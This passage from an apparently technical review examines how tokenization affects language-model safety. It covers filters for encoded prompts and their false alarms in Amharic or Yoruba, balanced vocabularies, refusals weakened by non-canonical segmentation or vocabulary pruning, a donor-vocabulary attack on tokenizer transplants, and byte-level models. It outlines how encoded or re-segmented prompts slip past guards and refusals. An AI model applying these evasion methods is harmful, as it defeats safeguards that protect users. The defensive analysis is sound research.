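With the toy tokenizer, [hug, s] passes this test, but [h, ug, s] fails because it decodes to "hugs", which re-encodes as [hug, s]. The test would also reject some legitimate transcripts, because models occasionally generate non-canonical sequences themselves. A server could make an exception for sequences that match its record of what the model generated.

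### Short tokens as a warning sign

Encoded text rarely contains the long character sequences that a tokenizer learned from ordinary writing, so it needs more and shorter tokens. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, use this as a filter. They calculate

c = number of characters / number of tokens

and flag a prompt if c falls below a threshold. Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, which is below the threshold of 2.92.

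Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: Base64, binary, a substitution cipher, reversed text, and digits in place of letters. They tested the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The filter told each kind of disguised text from normal text with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy. They apparently chose the thresholds using the same prompts they tested on, so accuracy on new data could be lower.

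They don't report a false alarm rate, but the accuracy figures put a limit on it. Each comparison used equal numbers of normal and disguised prompts. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five disguises, so the filter flagged at most about 0.8% of the normal prompts, which would be the rate if every error was a false alarm. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. Most of the errors probably were false alarms, because four very different disguises gave the same accuracy and had only the normal prompts in common. If one in 1,000 messages to a service is encoded, a false alarm rate of 0.8% would mean about eight false alarms for each real detection.

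False alarms would be far more common in languages that the tokenizer splits finely. If T is the threshold and F the fragmentation rate, normal text passes only if its words average at least T × F characters, counting the space after each word. The table applies Llama 3.2's threshold of 2.71 to fragmentation rates from *The African Language Tax*. (The English rate is the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss.)

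| Language | Tokens per word | Characters per word needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Yoruba | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Amharic | 11.9 | 32.2 |

English passes easily. Swahili would be near the limit, Yoruba would often fail because many of its words are short, and Amharic would almost always fail.

Zychlinski and Kainan saw the same problem in Chinese and Arabic. They suggest first running the text through GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits many Chinese characters into several byte tokens. Decoded separately, each of these tokens produces at least one symbol, often a replacement character. A Chinese greeting of three characters becomes six tokens, so the decoded pieces together are at least twice as long as the text. For the English prompts, disguised or not, the pieces together were exactly as long as the text. The filter can exempt any text whose decoded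 pieces are longer in total than the original. This prevents false alarms in Chinese and Arabic but leaves disguised text in those scripts unchecked. It wouldn't help with Swahili, which uses plain Latin letters.

The study didn't test computer code, which often contains abbreviations, brackets and random-looking keys that need many short tokens. Web pages and emails also use Base64 for images and attachments. To find a disguised passage inside a normal message, Zychlinski and Kainan propose checking every run of five tokens, and they demonstrate this on one example. A 500-token message has 496 of these runs, so a single serial number in a program could trigger a false alarm.

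A few misspellings, however, would rarely trigger the filter. Suppose a message has 115 characters and 24 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. If misspelling three words adds six tokens, the ratio falls only to 3.8.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a language model on the prompt and calculates

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)), summed over all n tokens.

In Zychlinski and Kainan's tests with three small models, perplexity alone didn't clearly separate normal from disguised prompts, but combining it with characters per token did. One likely reason is that some disguised text is easy to predict. If a prompt consists of zeros and ones, and the model gives each digit a probability of one half, the perplexity is only 2. The English prompts in Aswal and Jaiswal's study averaged 23 or more. A perplexity filter also takes more compute than measuring characters per token, because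 it has to run a model, while a service tokenizes every prompt anyway.

Both filters measure how unusual a text is, not how harmful, so blocking every flagged message would shut out people who write in Amharic or mix Hindi with English. A service could instead send flagged messages to a stronger guard that can decode them or process their language.

### Vocabularies balanced across languages

Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, which favours the languages with the most text. Foroutan and colleagues changed this rule. At each step, their method, parity-aware BPE, finds the language with the lowest compression rate,

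CR(ℓ) = length of the text in language ℓ / number of tokens.

Parity-aware BPE chooses each merge from the language that is currently worst compressed. It merges the most frequent pair in that language and applies that merge to every language. To compare languages fairly, it measures compression on translations of the same sentences. Suppose a set of sentences takes 20,000 tokens in English, 31,000 in Hindi and 60,000 in Amharic. Parity-aware BPE would choose merges from Amharic until another language became the worst compressed. Once the vocabulary is complete, encoding works as in ordinary BPE.

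Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. Parity-aware BPE reduced the coefficient by up to 89%, and models trained with it performed about as well on 12 multilingual benchmarks as models trained with ordinary BPE. Developers can also use ordinary BPE for some merges and then switch to the parity rule for the rest.

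A balanced vocabulary would let a guard with a short window check more Amharic text at a time, and the amount of text covered by a rule that waits for two unsafe tokens would differ less between languages. It would probably help less with refusals, because moderate fragmentation seems to explain little of the refusal gap between languages. It might also contain more under-trained tokens, because merges chosen from a language with little text produce tokens that rarely appear in training unless the developer also adds text in that language.

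### Changing the vocabulary of a trained model

A balanced vocabulary helps only a model that hasn't been trained yet. For an existing model, developers can prune tokens they don't need or transplant a tokenizer from another model. As Ghosh and Jyothi note in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, both changes can give the model segmentations it didn't see in pretraining. If a developer removes "hug" from the toy vocabulary, "hugs" becomes [h, ug, s]. This sequence is as unfamiliar to the model as before, but it is now canonical, so every user who types the word will send it, including users who can submit only text. Pruning could therefore accidentally weaken refusals in the same way an attacker does by choosing the segmentation.

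Transplanting a tokenizer also requires new rows in the input table. Methods that avoid further training typically describe each new token as a weighted sum of tokens that both models share,

e_new = Σ cᵢeᵢ.

They find the weights cᵢ in the donor model and reuse them with the recipient's rows, where they can produce a very different vector. According to *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), an attacker can make the recipient fail when it generates text by altering only the donor's vocabulary, without poisoning any training data or changing the recipient model's weights. A developer who borrows a tokenizer therefore has to trust its source.

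Further training on ordinary text can teach a model its new tokens, but it may not restore refusals. When Wolf and colleagues taught OLMo unfamiliar segmentations using only harmless prompts, adversarial segmentation succeeded only slightly less often.

No one seems to have published a comparison of refusal rates before and after a developer replaces a whole tokenizer. The closest evidence comes from GlitchPatch, which re-encoded only glitch tokens and reduced unsafe answers. A proper test would use harmful and harmless prompts in several languages and measure refusals before the change, immediately after it, and after any further training.

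### One byte, one token

A tokenizer could also do without merges. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes. They cut its vocabulary table from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the 256 byte tokens and some special markers, and left all other weights in place. They then trained the model for about 179 hours on eight GPUs. It first learned how bytes spell words and Chinese characters from dictionaries and from dialogues written by the original model, then trained mainly on encyclopedia text.

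The table compares the two versions without step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| English spelling and word tasks (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Identifying Chinese homophones | 96.5% | 57.5% |
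| English characters written per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |

Byte-level models avoid several tokenizer problems by design. Each text has only one byte sequence, so even someone who controls the token IDs can't retokenize it. There are no leftover merges to become under-trained tokens. Any two byte-level models divide text in the same places, and re-encoding a valid transcript gives back the tokens the model wrote.

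A model that generates text byte by byte can make a new kind of error, choosing a wrong byte in the middle of a character. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, a multiplication sign became a geometric shape. Other errors produced invalid bytes that decode to a replacement character, which would also corrupt the text a monitor reads. A filter on the model's output can prevent invalid bytes but not wrong characters.

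The byte version also lost the ability to use some languages. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 22 languages, asking it to copy a sentence, translate one, and answer a question about a capital city. Without reasoning, it copied the sentence correctly in all 22 languages but wrote usable translations and answers in only 11, compared with 21 for the original model. In Hindi, it answered that the capital of India was "Hindi". Since it could still copy the text, Zhang and colleagues blame the additional training, which used only Chinese and English. The model could have lost refusals in other languages in the same way, but none of the seven benchmarks in their main comparison measures refusal.

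Languages are still unequal when a model reads bytes, because the same text takes more bytes in Telugu than in English. A model that can decode Base64 may also have been trained without any examples of refusing requests written in Base64.

Speed is the main practical obstacle. The byte version took 6.5 times as long to start answering a long Chinese prompt. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that byte models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

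### Models that learn where to divide text

Newer byte models save time by grouping bytes into patches, so the largest part of the network runs once per patch instead of once per byte. They differ in how they choose patch boundaries. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new patch where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. Aleph Alpha's model splits text into words by a fixed Unicode rule, then turns the bytes of each word into one vector.

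H-Net learns the patch boundaries during training. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which builds on H-Net, describes the steps. An encoder processes the bytes, a routing module sets where each patch ends, and the main network processes one vector per patch. The model then expands the results back to bytes, and a decoder predicts the next byte. The grouping can be repeated, so two stages that each shorten the sequence threefold shorten it about ninefold in total.

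The routing module compares neighbouring bytes. If q and k are vectors computed from the activations at two adjacent bytes, the boundary score is

p = ½(1 − cos(q, k)).

The score is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The model places a boundary where the score is high enough. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), the paper that introduced H-Net, reports that even the one-stage version outperformed standard tokenized models.

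In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the pretrained Olmo 3 7B into a model of this kind for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Their routing module also looks one byte ahead. A module that looks only backwards can't determine whether "flower" will continue as "flowers" or "flowerbed", so it may end the patch one letter late, as "flowerb". Bolmo scored higher than Olmo 3 on tests of character understanding (75.1% compared with 56.0%) but lower on mathematics (48.9% compared with 55.3%).

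Byte input also seems to help with altered text. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a tokenized model with seven billion parameters solved 32.9% of a set of programming problems, but only 14.9% when the prompts contained changes such as different spacing. A byte-level model of the same size scored lower on normal prompts, at 26.2%, but fell only to 18.7%, so it kept 71% of its score while the tokenized model kept 45%. The difference was largest for changes in spacing and indentation.

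But learned patches can reintroduce some of the tokenizer's weaknesses. A misspelling may move patch boundaries, just as it moves token boundaries. This is especially likely in Bolmo, because Minixhofer and colleagues trained its routing module to copy Olmo's tokenizer, and it learned to do so with more than 99% accuracy. Bolmo also keeps Olmo's input table. At each byte, it adds the row for the longest Olmo token that ends there, so an under-trained token's row could still affect the model unless later training repaired it. People who type text can't choose the patch boundaries directly, but someone who runs the model could override them.

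### Whether refusals survive the conversion

The main tests of Bolmo cover knowledge, mathematics, code and character understanding, but not refusal. Bolmo comes from a pretrained model without safety training, so a refusal test would be of little use until a developer adds that training.

Minixhofer and colleagues found a way to transfer Olmo 3's later training to Bolmo with little compute. They took the difference between the weights of the base Olmo 3 and a version trained to follow instructions, then added it to Bolmo's main network. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. The same method might transfer refusals from a safety-trained Olmo, but they didn't test this.

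Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, could also transfer refusals to a byte-level model. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trains an H-Net-style model in two stages to match a tokenized one, even though the two split text in different places. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) notes that byte probabilities can represent a tokenized model's output exactly. A byte model trained this way on harmful prompts could learn the original's refusals, but it would also learn the original's failures to refuse, so if the original answers harmful requests in Swahili, an exact copy will too.
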